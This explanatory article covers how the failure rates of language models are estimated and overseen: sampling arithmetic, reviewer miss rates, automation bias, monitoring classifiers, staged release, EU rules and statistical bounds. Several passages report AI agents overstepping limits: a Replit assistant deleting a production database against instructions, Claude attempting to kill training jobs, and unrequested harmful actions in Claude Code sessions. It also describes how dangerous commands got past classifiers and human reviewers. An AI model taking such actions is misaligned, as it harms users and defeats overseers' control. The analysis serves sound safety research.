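# Human oversight, statistical testing and rare failures in language models

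## What is tested, and what counts as a rare failure

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which also increasingly work as agents that edit files, run code and place orders. Developers, customers, researchers and regulators want to know how often a model fails. One way to find out is human oversight, in which people review the model's outputs or actions and can correct or stop them. Another is statistical testing, in which someone runs the model on a sample of cases and uses the results to estimate how often it fails in the population the sample came from.

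Neither human oversight nor statistical testing can cover a model's whole behaviour space, meaning every input it could receive with every output it could give in reply. That space is far too large to list. Rare failures, also called tail failures, are therefore the hard part of the subject, because their rate is so low that an ordinary test set will probably contain none.

A failure here is an output or action that is unacceptable under a stated rule, whether wrong or harmful. The measured failure rate depends on that rule. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) counts as a failure any reply that the grader (the person, program or model that judges outputs) does not label safe and coherent. Gibberish therefore counts alongside dangerous advice, and anyone who reads the failure rate as a rate of harm will overestimate the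 harm.

### Why the same query can pass and then fail

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an engineering report from Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes how Claude computes a probability for each possible next token. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, usually after discarding the least likely tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most probable token, which engineers call greedy sampling. Higher temperatures give unlikely tokens a better chance.

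A language model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated, so one unlikely token can change the rest of the reply. Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 999 times in 1,000. The other time, it begins as if to help, and a helpful opening is most likely to be followed by more help. Someone who tried the request twenty times would almost certainly see twenty refusals.

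In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this hidden quantity the elicitation probability of a query. It is the probability that the model produces the failure when a tester fixes the query and samples one output. Although any single output either fails or does not, this probability can lie anywhere between zero and one, and Jones and colleagues found many queries where it was small but not zero.

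A failure can be rare because the input is unusual, though the model may fail on that input nearly every time, or because the model seldom produces the bad output on an ordinary input.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) shows that failures cluster on particular inputs. The study tested 34 models on a set of medical questions. When the models answered without reference material, the average rate of high-risk errors per question was 12.0%, but more than half of the models made such an error on each of the 15 worst questions, and 97.1% did on the worst one. A test that left out those 15 questions would make the models look much safer.

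*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on unusual outputs. The researchers gave 313 harmful queries, without any trickery in the wording, to five models trained to refuse such requests. With one greedy reply per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies per query at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

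Besides the larger number of replies, a change in temperature and errors by the automatic judge that graded the replies could have raised those figures. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63% of queries as having produced harm. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge wrongly flagged replies less often than that, at least for Olmo.

A less extreme experiment supports the same conclusion. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that judging from a single reply misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and it recommends at least three replies per prompt. That is sensible for prompts where a model's replies often vary, but three replies will almost never expose a failure that occurs once in a thousand.

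The overall failure rate combines both sources. If D(x) is the share of traffic that consists of query x, and e(x) is that query's elicitation probability, then for single replies

p = the sum over all queries x of D(x) × e(x).

Very different models can share the same p, say one in ten million. One model might fail every time on a query that makes up one ten-millionth of its traffic. Another might have an elicitation probability of one in ten thousand on one query in every thousand, and zero on the rest. Repeating queries would help with the second model, since a tester who ran one of the risky queries 10,000 times would more likely than not see the failure. It would not help with the first model, because the tester would see the failure the first time they tried the right query and would never see it by repeating other queries.

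### Accuracy, safety and the unit of failure

An accuracy metric measures how often a model does its task correctly. A score of 87.3 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, means that the model answered 87.3% of the questions correctly. A safety metric measures how often the model stays within some limit on its conduct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, uses the "safe completion rate", which is the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions violate OpenAI's safety policies.

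A reply can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Correct instructions for making a poison are accurate but unsafe, while a wrong date for a battle is inaccurate but almost always harmless. The two measures also usually use different test cases. OpenAI built its safety test from conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A 5% failure rate on such a test would not mean that one user in twenty receives an unsafe reply.

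Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that capability research demonstrates that a behaviour is present, whereas safety research has to demonstrate that one is absent. One correct proof is enough to show that a model can prove a theorem, but a thousand safe replies do not show that the next one will be safe.

The failure rate is the probability that one case ends in a failure, so the number means little until its author states what a case is. A case might be a turn (one reply), a whole conversation, or a complete agent task. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week, a rate seven times as high. These figures describe distress in users, not failures of the model, but a failure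 rate can also change with the unit counted.

The gap can be much wider. In August 2025 a fault at Anthropic began sending some requests to the wrong servers, which degraded the replies. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Over the whole period, about 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Someone could truthfully quote the first figure to play the incident down or the last to play it up.

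Converting a per-turn failure rate to a per-conversation rate requires an assumption about how failures are distributed across turns. If each turn fails independently with probability q, a conversation of k turns contains a failure with probability 1 - (1 - q)^k, or roughly kq when that product is small. For example, if one turn in ten million fails, about one in a million ten-turn conversations contains a failure. But the failure rate may vary between turns. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows, so a rate measured on opening turns may understate the rate on later ones. Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn safety results separately for its model Claude Opus 5, so readers can compare them.

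Agent tasks raise the chance of a rare failure further, because one task may involve hundreds of calls to outside software. If one step in 10,000 goes wrong, a task of 300 steps has about a 3% chance of containing a bad step. A bad step does not always spoil the task, and Anthropic's evaluations missed the 2025 faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

### From one case to ten million a day

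Let p be the failure rate and n the number of cases, and suppose that the cases are independent, so that the result of one does not alter the chances in another. One case passes without a failure with probability 1 - p. All n pass with probability (1 - p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^n,

and the expected number of failures, meaning the average over many repetitions, is np. When p is tiny, the chance of at least one failure is very close to 1 - e^(-np), so it depends almost entirely on the expected number.

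An invented model, the example assistant, handles ten million conversations a day, and each conversation counts as one case. If its failure rate is one in ten million, it fails once a day on average. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%, so about 37% of days pass without any. Over a week, the expected number of failures is seven and the chance of at least one is 99.9%. To average only one failure a year, the assistant would need a failure rate of one in 3.65 billion.

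| Failure rate per conversation | Expected failures of the example assistant | Chance that 10,000 test conversations contain at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 a day | above 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 a day | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 a day | 0.1% |
| 2.7 in 10 billion | 1 a year | 0.0003% |

The test size in the last column is larger than usual. Jones and colleagues say that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions of queries a day. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that even a run of a million samples is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The formula above again gives a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure.

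The expected number of harmful outputs, np for n queries at a failure rate of p, is close to the probability of at least one only when np is far below 1. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat the two as roughly equal for a million daily queries at a rate of one in a million, where np is 1 and the true probability is 63%. Their larger point, that such a model would produce about one harmful output a day on average, still holds.

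Real queries differ in their elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues calculate the "aggregate risk" of a particular set of n queries by multiplying together each query's chance of passing and subtracting the product from 1. If the queries are independent random draws from one population, the average aggregate risk over those draws is given by the simple formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the overall failure rate.

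Independence is the shakier assumption. Broadwater models repeated replies as independent trials but calls this a practical approximation and warns that shared server conditions may link one output to the next. Anthropic's misrouted requests were linked in this way, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Such clustering leaves the expected number of failures, np, unchanged but changes the chance of at least one failure. If the example assistant averaged one failure a day but its failures came in bursts of a hundred, there would be a burst about every hundred days and no failures in between. A tester who sampled between bursts would learn very little about them.

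### When a rare failure matters

A model that succeeds in 99.9% of conversations would score very well on most benchmarks, but at the example assistant's volume it would fail 10,000 times a day. How much this matters depends on what the failures are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that an average success rate counts a harmless formatting error the same as the deletion of someone's files. They cite an incident in which an assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

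The classical remedy is to multiply the probability of a failure by its severity. This helps, but it can hide how the harm is distributed and whether it can be undone. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand contains a formatting slip that wastes a minute of the user's time. The example assistant then wastes about 167 hours a day, spread over 10,000 people who can each ask again. Suppose instead that one conversation in ten million wipes a firm's records, and that rebuilding them takes 167 hours of work. The expected loss is the same, but in the second case it all falls on one firm, and it may be permanent if no backup exists.

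Rabanser and colleagues face the same difficulty with their safety score, which is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, where the worst severity is 1. If one task in ten million ends in a catastrophic violation, the score is still 0.9999999. For this sort of reason, they leave safety out of their overall reliability average and set a hard constraint against any deterioration in it.

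The tolerable failure rate also depends on the use. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a separate "failure budget" for each application, so that a credit decision system and an internal search tool would not share one even if they run on the same model. However, the proposed weights seem too low for the worst failures. A critical failure counts as 3 and a low-severity failure as 0.5, so six low-severity failures count as much as one critical failure.

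This kind of scrutiny is needed for severe and irreversible failures. For mild errors that users can notice and reverse, an average is a good enough summary, and there is no need to search for a typo that occurs once in ten million conversations. Navaie argues that the evidence behind a safety claim should be stricter when the possible harm is graver and harder to undo. He cites commercial aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but only as an analogy, because AI lacks the long accident records and stable conditions that make such a figure meaningful.

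A test that finds no failures is weak evidence that failures of this kind are absent. OpenAI amended its GPT-6 Astra report six days after publication to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The example assistant has ten million conversations a day, so a version that fails once a day would still pass a test of 10,000 conversations 99.9% of the time. No staff could read all ten million, which leaves the question of what a sample can establish.

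## How much of a model's behaviour people can check

People who call for full human oversight of a language model may want someone to check every output it could produce, every output it does produce, or only the outputs above a certain level of risk. No budget would be enough to check every possible output. Checking every actual output is possible with enough money, but it would be enormously expensive for a popular assistant. Checking only the risky outputs is affordable, but it requires a way to identify them.

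### Every possible output

A model builds its replies from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically 100,000 of them. With 100,000 choices at each position, there are 10^10 possible strings of two tokens and 10^100 of twenty. Twenty tokens make about fifteen English words, or roughly one sentence. If ten billion people had each read one string per second since the Big Bang, they would have read about 4 × 10^27 by now.

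Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, but even without them there would be far too many to check. If only two tokens made sense at each position, a reply of 500 tokens (less than a page) could still be written in 2^500 ways, or about 3 × 10^150. The checker would also need to know the input, because the same reply can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another.

Even with a complete list of a model's possible replies, people would still need to know how probable the terrible ones are. The list would certainly contain some, because a model gives almost every string some probability before the software discards the least likely tokens.

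This counting argument rules out checking the cases one at a time, but some general guarantees may still be possible. A mathematician can prove a statement about all whole numbers without checking each one, and engineers can sometimes do something similar for a narrow system. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that the designers of such a system can define strict limits and have software enforce them, as in medical pumps with fixed dose ranges. Such a pump will not exceed its maximum dose, whatever command a language model sends. But the designers have to state in advance exactly what the system must not do, and nobody knows how to write such a rule for open-ended conversation.

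### Every actual output

Reading the example assistant's ten million daily conversations would take 500,000 hours at three minutes each. A reviewer who reads for six hours a day can read 120 conversations, so the company would need about 83,000 reviewers on duty every day, or about 117,000 employees if each worked five days a week. A second reader for each conversation would double both figures.

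In mid-2025, ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day from more than 700 million weekly users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count* gives the daily figure for December 2024 as one billion. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a marketing firm's guide, still lists 2.5 billion as OpenAI's latest official count, although weekly users passed one billion in August 2026. Current traffic is therefore probably higher, especially since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

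If a reviewer spent only ten seconds on each message and its reply, checking 2.5 billion messages would take almost seven million hours, or the daily work of about 1.2 million people.

A company could more easily afford a hundred reviewers. They would read 12,000 of the example assistant's conversations a day, or 0.12% of the total. If the assistant failed once a day and the reviewers picked conversations at random, they would find a failure about once every 830 days.

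Reviewers who read conversations after they end cannot prevent harm those conversations have already caused. Manheim and Homewood use "control" only for measures that act before or during a system's operation, and "oversight" largely for finding and correcting failures afterwards. To stop a bad reply, a reviewer would have to read it before the user did, which would make every user wait for every answer.

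Three minutes may also be far too short to check an agent's work. Manheim and Homewood argue that live human review of a model's changes to complex software is not meaningful, because even the software's developers often do not understand what a change will do. They look to automated tests or formal guarantees instead.

### Outputs above a risk threshold

The remaining option is to save people's attention for cases in which a mistake would do serious harm. A company can require approval for risky actions, so that an agent has to wait for someone to agree before it deletes a database. It can have the system escalate cases it cannot settle to a person. It can also have people review conversations that a filter has flagged, usually after those conversations have ended.

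Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that automatically approves or blocks the agent's actions before they run. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

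Filtering greatly reduces the number of conversations people have to read. If a filter sent them one in every thousand of the example assistant's conversations, they would have 10,000 to read each day, which 83 reviewers could manage. Missing typos in the rest would do little harm. Many of the worst failures also end in a recognisable kind of action, such as a payment or a deletion. Software can hold every large payment for approval without judging whether the payment is wise, so a rule like this can stop a failure that nobody foresaw.

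People also seem to take more care over large decisions than small ones. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Users may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, so the 39% suggests that they read the plans but does not show that they would spot a dangerous one.

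When a model produces few outputs, people can check all of them. A clinic that uses a model to draft a hundred letters a day could have someone read every letter before it is sent, which would take five hours. Hospitals have long done this with breast screening, where a radiologist looks at every patient's images. If the reader reliably noticed bad letters, the clinic could protect its patients without estimating the model's failure rate.

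At high volume, protection depends first on the filter, because reviewers cannot correct a failure that never reaches them. The failures that do reach them are also hard to find. If the example assistant fails once a day and the filter catches nine failures in ten, the 83 reviewers would read 10,000 flagged conversations a day to find, on average, 0.9 failures.

### How well people spot rare failures

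Psychologists have studied this sort of task for decades, mostly with images. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for a tool among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists use the term "prevalence effect" for this tendency to miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare.

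The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Fifty showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, with cancer in half of the cases, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic.

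One reading took place in a clinic and the other in a laboratory, so prevalence was not the only difference between them. Evans and colleagues reply that the radiologists should, if anything, have tried harder in the clinic, where they believed real patients depended on them.

If reviewers of the example assistant also missed 30% of failures, 83,000 people reading every conversation would still miss about 110 a year. The true number could be higher, because any particular type of failure is rarer than failures overall, and people may miss rarer failures more often. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, examined millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those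 that appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demand much more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. Rarity had no significant effect on their ability to tell targets from other things, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The average effect on how much evidence people demanded was very large, at about 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies reported bigger effects, so selective publication may have inflated it.

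These results apply only roughly to people who read conversations. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of searches, far more often than one in ten million. The effect was also larger when experimenters told people after each search whether they had been right, and reviewers of live traffic seldom get feedback that quickly.

An experiment by Anthropic comes much closer to reviewing a model. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment and approve or reject its actions. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, which suggests that people had started approving by habit.

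Anthropic sells the automated alternative, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, so people may do better in real work. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) tested one way to help reviewers, which was to mix in extra searches with known targets and give people feedback on each. People missed fewer targets, but the benefit for each type of target depended on how often that type appeared in the extra searches. A company could likewise plant known failures among the conversations its reviewers read, and would also learn their miss rate. But it could plant only failures it had already thought of, and the reviewers might improve little at spotting others.

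### Over-reliance on automated advice

A reviewer who checks a model's work usually sees the model's answer before forming an opinion. This makes automation bias more likely, which is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations despite evidence against them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

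Experience partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

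Reviewers may still miss a model's errors when they are shown the reasons for its recommendation. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect.

Warning doctors about each case seems to work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained serious errors. Some of the doctors also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9.

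The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a model with rare failures would be. A reviewer of the example assistant might read thousands of good replies before the first bad one, and so would have much more reason to trust it than the radiologists had after ten correct suggestions. Reviewers could protect themselves by reaching their own answer before looking at the model's, but then the model would save them little time.

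### Review of live traffic by other models

A company can use a second model to examine all ten million of the example assistant's conversations, which are too many for people to read, and fatigue will not affect the model's performance. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and this rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

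In the same experiment, the classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers had rejected only six of those. If they had rejected these commands at the same rate as the rest, they would have caught about seventeen. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, so two layers of review may catch fewer failures than expected from their separate success rates.

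A monitoring model can prevent harm if it can block actions before they run. Anthropic describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to shut down processes on about two thousand computing units, which would have destroyed training runs in progress. The monitoring classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic also forbids the classifier to approve some actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination.

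Other monitoring finds harm only after it has happened. In a study of real use in May and June 2026, Anthropic took Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting records from a working database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions in which people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of sessions with the automated classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the study could not count harm in sessions that the safety system had failed to flag.

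Some failures will unavoidably be discovered late. A company has to decide within moments whether to block an output, often before anyone could know the consequences. A wrong dose in a medical answer, for example, may look normal until the patient falls ill. Blocking every doubtful case would also interrupt many harmless ones, since most alarms can be false when failures are rare, so the company has a reason to let borderline cases through and examine them later.

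Developers still call for human review in some cases. Anthropic advises users to check Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes sending conversations to a small team of trained reviewers when the company's systems detect that a user is planning to harm others.

### Staged release

A developer can also limit the damage by giving a new model or feature to a few users first. Anthropic did this with the automated classifier in Claude Code. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company offered it as a research preview to customers on one business plan on 24 March 2026, and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August the classifier became the default for new sessions on several plans, but large organisations still had to switch it on.

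Staging helps most with failures that are uncommon but not extremely rare. Suppose a new version of the example assistant fails once in 100,000 conversations, and the company needs a week to notice the problem and withdraw the version. A full release would cause about 700 failures in that week, compared with about seven for a release to 1% of the traffic.

If the new version fails once in ten million conversations, the small release will probably not expose the failure. It covers 100,000 conversations a day, so the company would wait 100 days on average for the first failure. A two-week trial would have only a 13% chance of containing one. The first users may also differ from later ones. A group of professional programmers, for example, might never ask the questions that lead to failures when the general public uses the model.

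### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. A chat assistant does not fall into that class merely because many people use it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, degree of autonomy and setting.

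The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it for unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The article does not require a person to read every output. The closest it comes to requiring this is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

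The duty does not apply yet. The amending regulation of July 2026 sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

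Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The trial in Pakistan gives reason to doubt that awareness alone will help much, because those doctors had trained in judging AI output and still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. Manheim and Homewood argue more broadly that the Act assumes oversight is effective without offering evidence or clearly defining what would count. A company could appoint a reviewer with a stop button, but it would not know what share of failures the reviewer catches unless it measured that share.

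## How many tests a claimed failure rate needs

A company has to choose a tolerable failure rate before it can judge whether a test is big enough. It calculates that rate by dividing the number of failures it could accept over some period by the number of cases the model will handle in that time. The acceptable number depends on how severe the failure is, so each kind of failure needs its own target. If the company behind the example assistant could accept 10,000 formatting slips a day but only one wiped database a year, its targets are one in a thousand for the slips and one in 3.65 billion for the wiped databases.

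The company might instead aim for a year with no wiped databases. For a 99% chance of that, the expected number of failures has to be about 0.01, or a failure rate of about one in 360 billion.

Engineers in older industries also set reliability targets according to how a system is used. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites targets of one failure in a thousand demands for the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, and a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per flight hour for aircraft flight control. The reactor software has to act only occasionally and has a simpler backup system, whereas flight control works continuously.

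### Error bars on an accuracy score

A test of 1,000 questions is enough to estimate an ordinary accuracy score to within a few percentage points. Suppose a model correctly answers 873 of 1,000 questions drawn at random from a larger pool. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample to another, is the square root of 0.873 × 0.127 / 1,000, or about 1.05 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 85.2% to 89.4%. Halving its width would take four times as many questions.

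Even a precise score of this kind can make a model look more dependable than it is. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four related prompts. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When the scoring required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and related prompts, those five averaged 85.8%, and the lowest scored 80.5%.

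Much of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each question, gets four in a row right 88.5% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who needs all four answers to be right. If a bookkeeper had such a model read receipts in batches of four, roughly one batch in nine would contain an error. The problem would probably be smaller for text, since errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the study.

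### What a clean test can show

The usual confidence interval is unreliable when failures are rare. If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only zero and wrongly implies that the model never fails. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for testing automated control systems, rejects such intervals because they contain the true rate much less often than they should when that rate is near zero.

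A better method starts from the probability of a clean test, meaning one without failures, which is (1 − p)^n for n independent cases at a failure rate of p. Setting this probability to 5% gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3

p ≈ 3/n,

because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. A model with a failure rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, so 3/n is the 95% upper confidence bound after a clean test. The 95% describes how often the method gives a bound at or above the true rate. It is not the probability that this particular model's rate lies below 3/n.

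After 10,000 clean tests, the example assistant could still be failing 3,000 times a day, and after a million, 30 times a day. Showing that it fails at most once a day takes 30 million clean tests. Showing that it fails at most once a year takes about 11 billion, as many as the conversations it handles in three years. The true rate may be far below these bounds, but the tests alone cannot show that.

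Failure-free tests must generally outnumber the cases they are meant to cover. A tester needs about 3N of them to show that a model will average at most one failure in N cases, and about 58N to show that it has at least a 95% chance of getting through all N cases without a failure.

A Bayesian calculation, which starts from an opinion about the failure rate and updates it with the results, leads to a similar conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993, as Littlewood explains, that after a system has run for some number of hours without failing, one can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will survive the same number again. A version of the argument for separate tests begins by treating every failure rate from zero to one as equally likely. After n clean tests, the chance that the next m cases are also clean is then

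(n + 1) / (n + m + 1),

which is about one half when m equals n. After a million clean tests, the example assistant would have only a 9% chance of getting through the next day without a failure. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 190 million clean tests. An analyst who had good grounds to expect a low rate from the start would need fewer, but would have to defend those grounds.

Raising the confidence level requires far fewer extra tests than lowering the target failure rate. At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/n, so Littlewood requires about 4,600 failure-free demands for a rate of one in 1,000 and 46,000 for one in 10,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the Sizewell B software, but the test cases did not represent real demands closely enough to support a direct claim about reliability. The experts who weighed all the evidence accepted one in 1,000 instead of the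 original requirement of one in 10,000.

### When some tests fail

If a test finds k failures, the tester can use the exact bound that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson devised. It is the failure rate at which a test of n cases would produce k failures or fewer just 5% of the time. The tester finds it by solving this equation for p:

the sum from j = 0 to k of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) = 0.05,

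where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. With no failures, the left side reduces to (1 − p)^n, and the answer is again about 3/n.

| Failures found | 95% upper bound after a million tests | Example assistant's failures at that rate | Tests needed to show at most one failure a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 per million | 30 a day | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.7 per million | 47 a day | 47 million |
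| 2 | 6.3 per million | 63 a day | 63 million |
| 5 | 10.5 per million | 105 a day | 105 million |
| 10 | 17.0 per million | 170 a day | 170 million |

A tester who finds one failure may therefore still be able to show that the rate is low, but needs a longer test to do so. As failures accumulate, the upper bound moves closer to the observed rate, from nearly five times that rate with one failure to 1.7 times with ten.

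The bound holds for any sample size, provided the tests are independent and all have the same chance of failure. To meet these conditions, GS and colleagues reset their simulator before each trial and draw fresh random disturbances.

### Certifying AI systems by sampling

Regulators could approve a system only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is below a set limit. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose this for high-risk AI systems, following the example of aircraft certification. They argue that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require developers to show that risks are acceptable, but give no number for acceptable risk and no technical method for checking that a system meets it.

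Levy and Perl propose a two-stage process. First, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs and variations over which the system must meet it. They compare this to setting a speed limit, a judgement about what society will tolerate that engineers should not make alone. Second, the developer uses samples to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, without needing access to the system's internals. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than the authority's figure. An outside body can repeat the test, and the developer must run it again after any material update.

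The second stage relies on two existing tools for neural networks that sort inputs into categories. The first, RoMA, makes many slightly altered copies of one input and, for each copy, records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong category. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed so that they do, RoMA uses that distribution to estimate how often an alteration would cause an error. The second tool, gRoMA, repeats the process for a random set of inputs, averages the results and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality. It includes only inputs that the network classified correctly before any alteration, so its score leaves out mistakes on unaltered inputs.

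Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic braking system for cars. They set a limit of one failure per billion operating hours and divide it among hazards such as glare and scratched lenses, according to how often each occurs. They present this as a proof of concept and have not certified a deployed system.

They also acknowledge that language models are a poor fit for RoMA, because the confidence scores often fail its check for a normal distribution when the alterations are typing errors. RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values in a comparison where researchers could count every case. That is accurate enough for an ordinary score, but an error of that size is more than a million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

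Hoeffding's inequality also gives a loose bound when failures are rare. For n tests, its 95% upper bound is the observed failure rate plus the square root of ln(20)/(2n). After a million tests with no failures, this is about 0.12%, while the exact bound is 0.0003%. For the example assistant, the Hoeffding bound allows up to about 12,000 failures a day, compared with about 30 under the exact bound.

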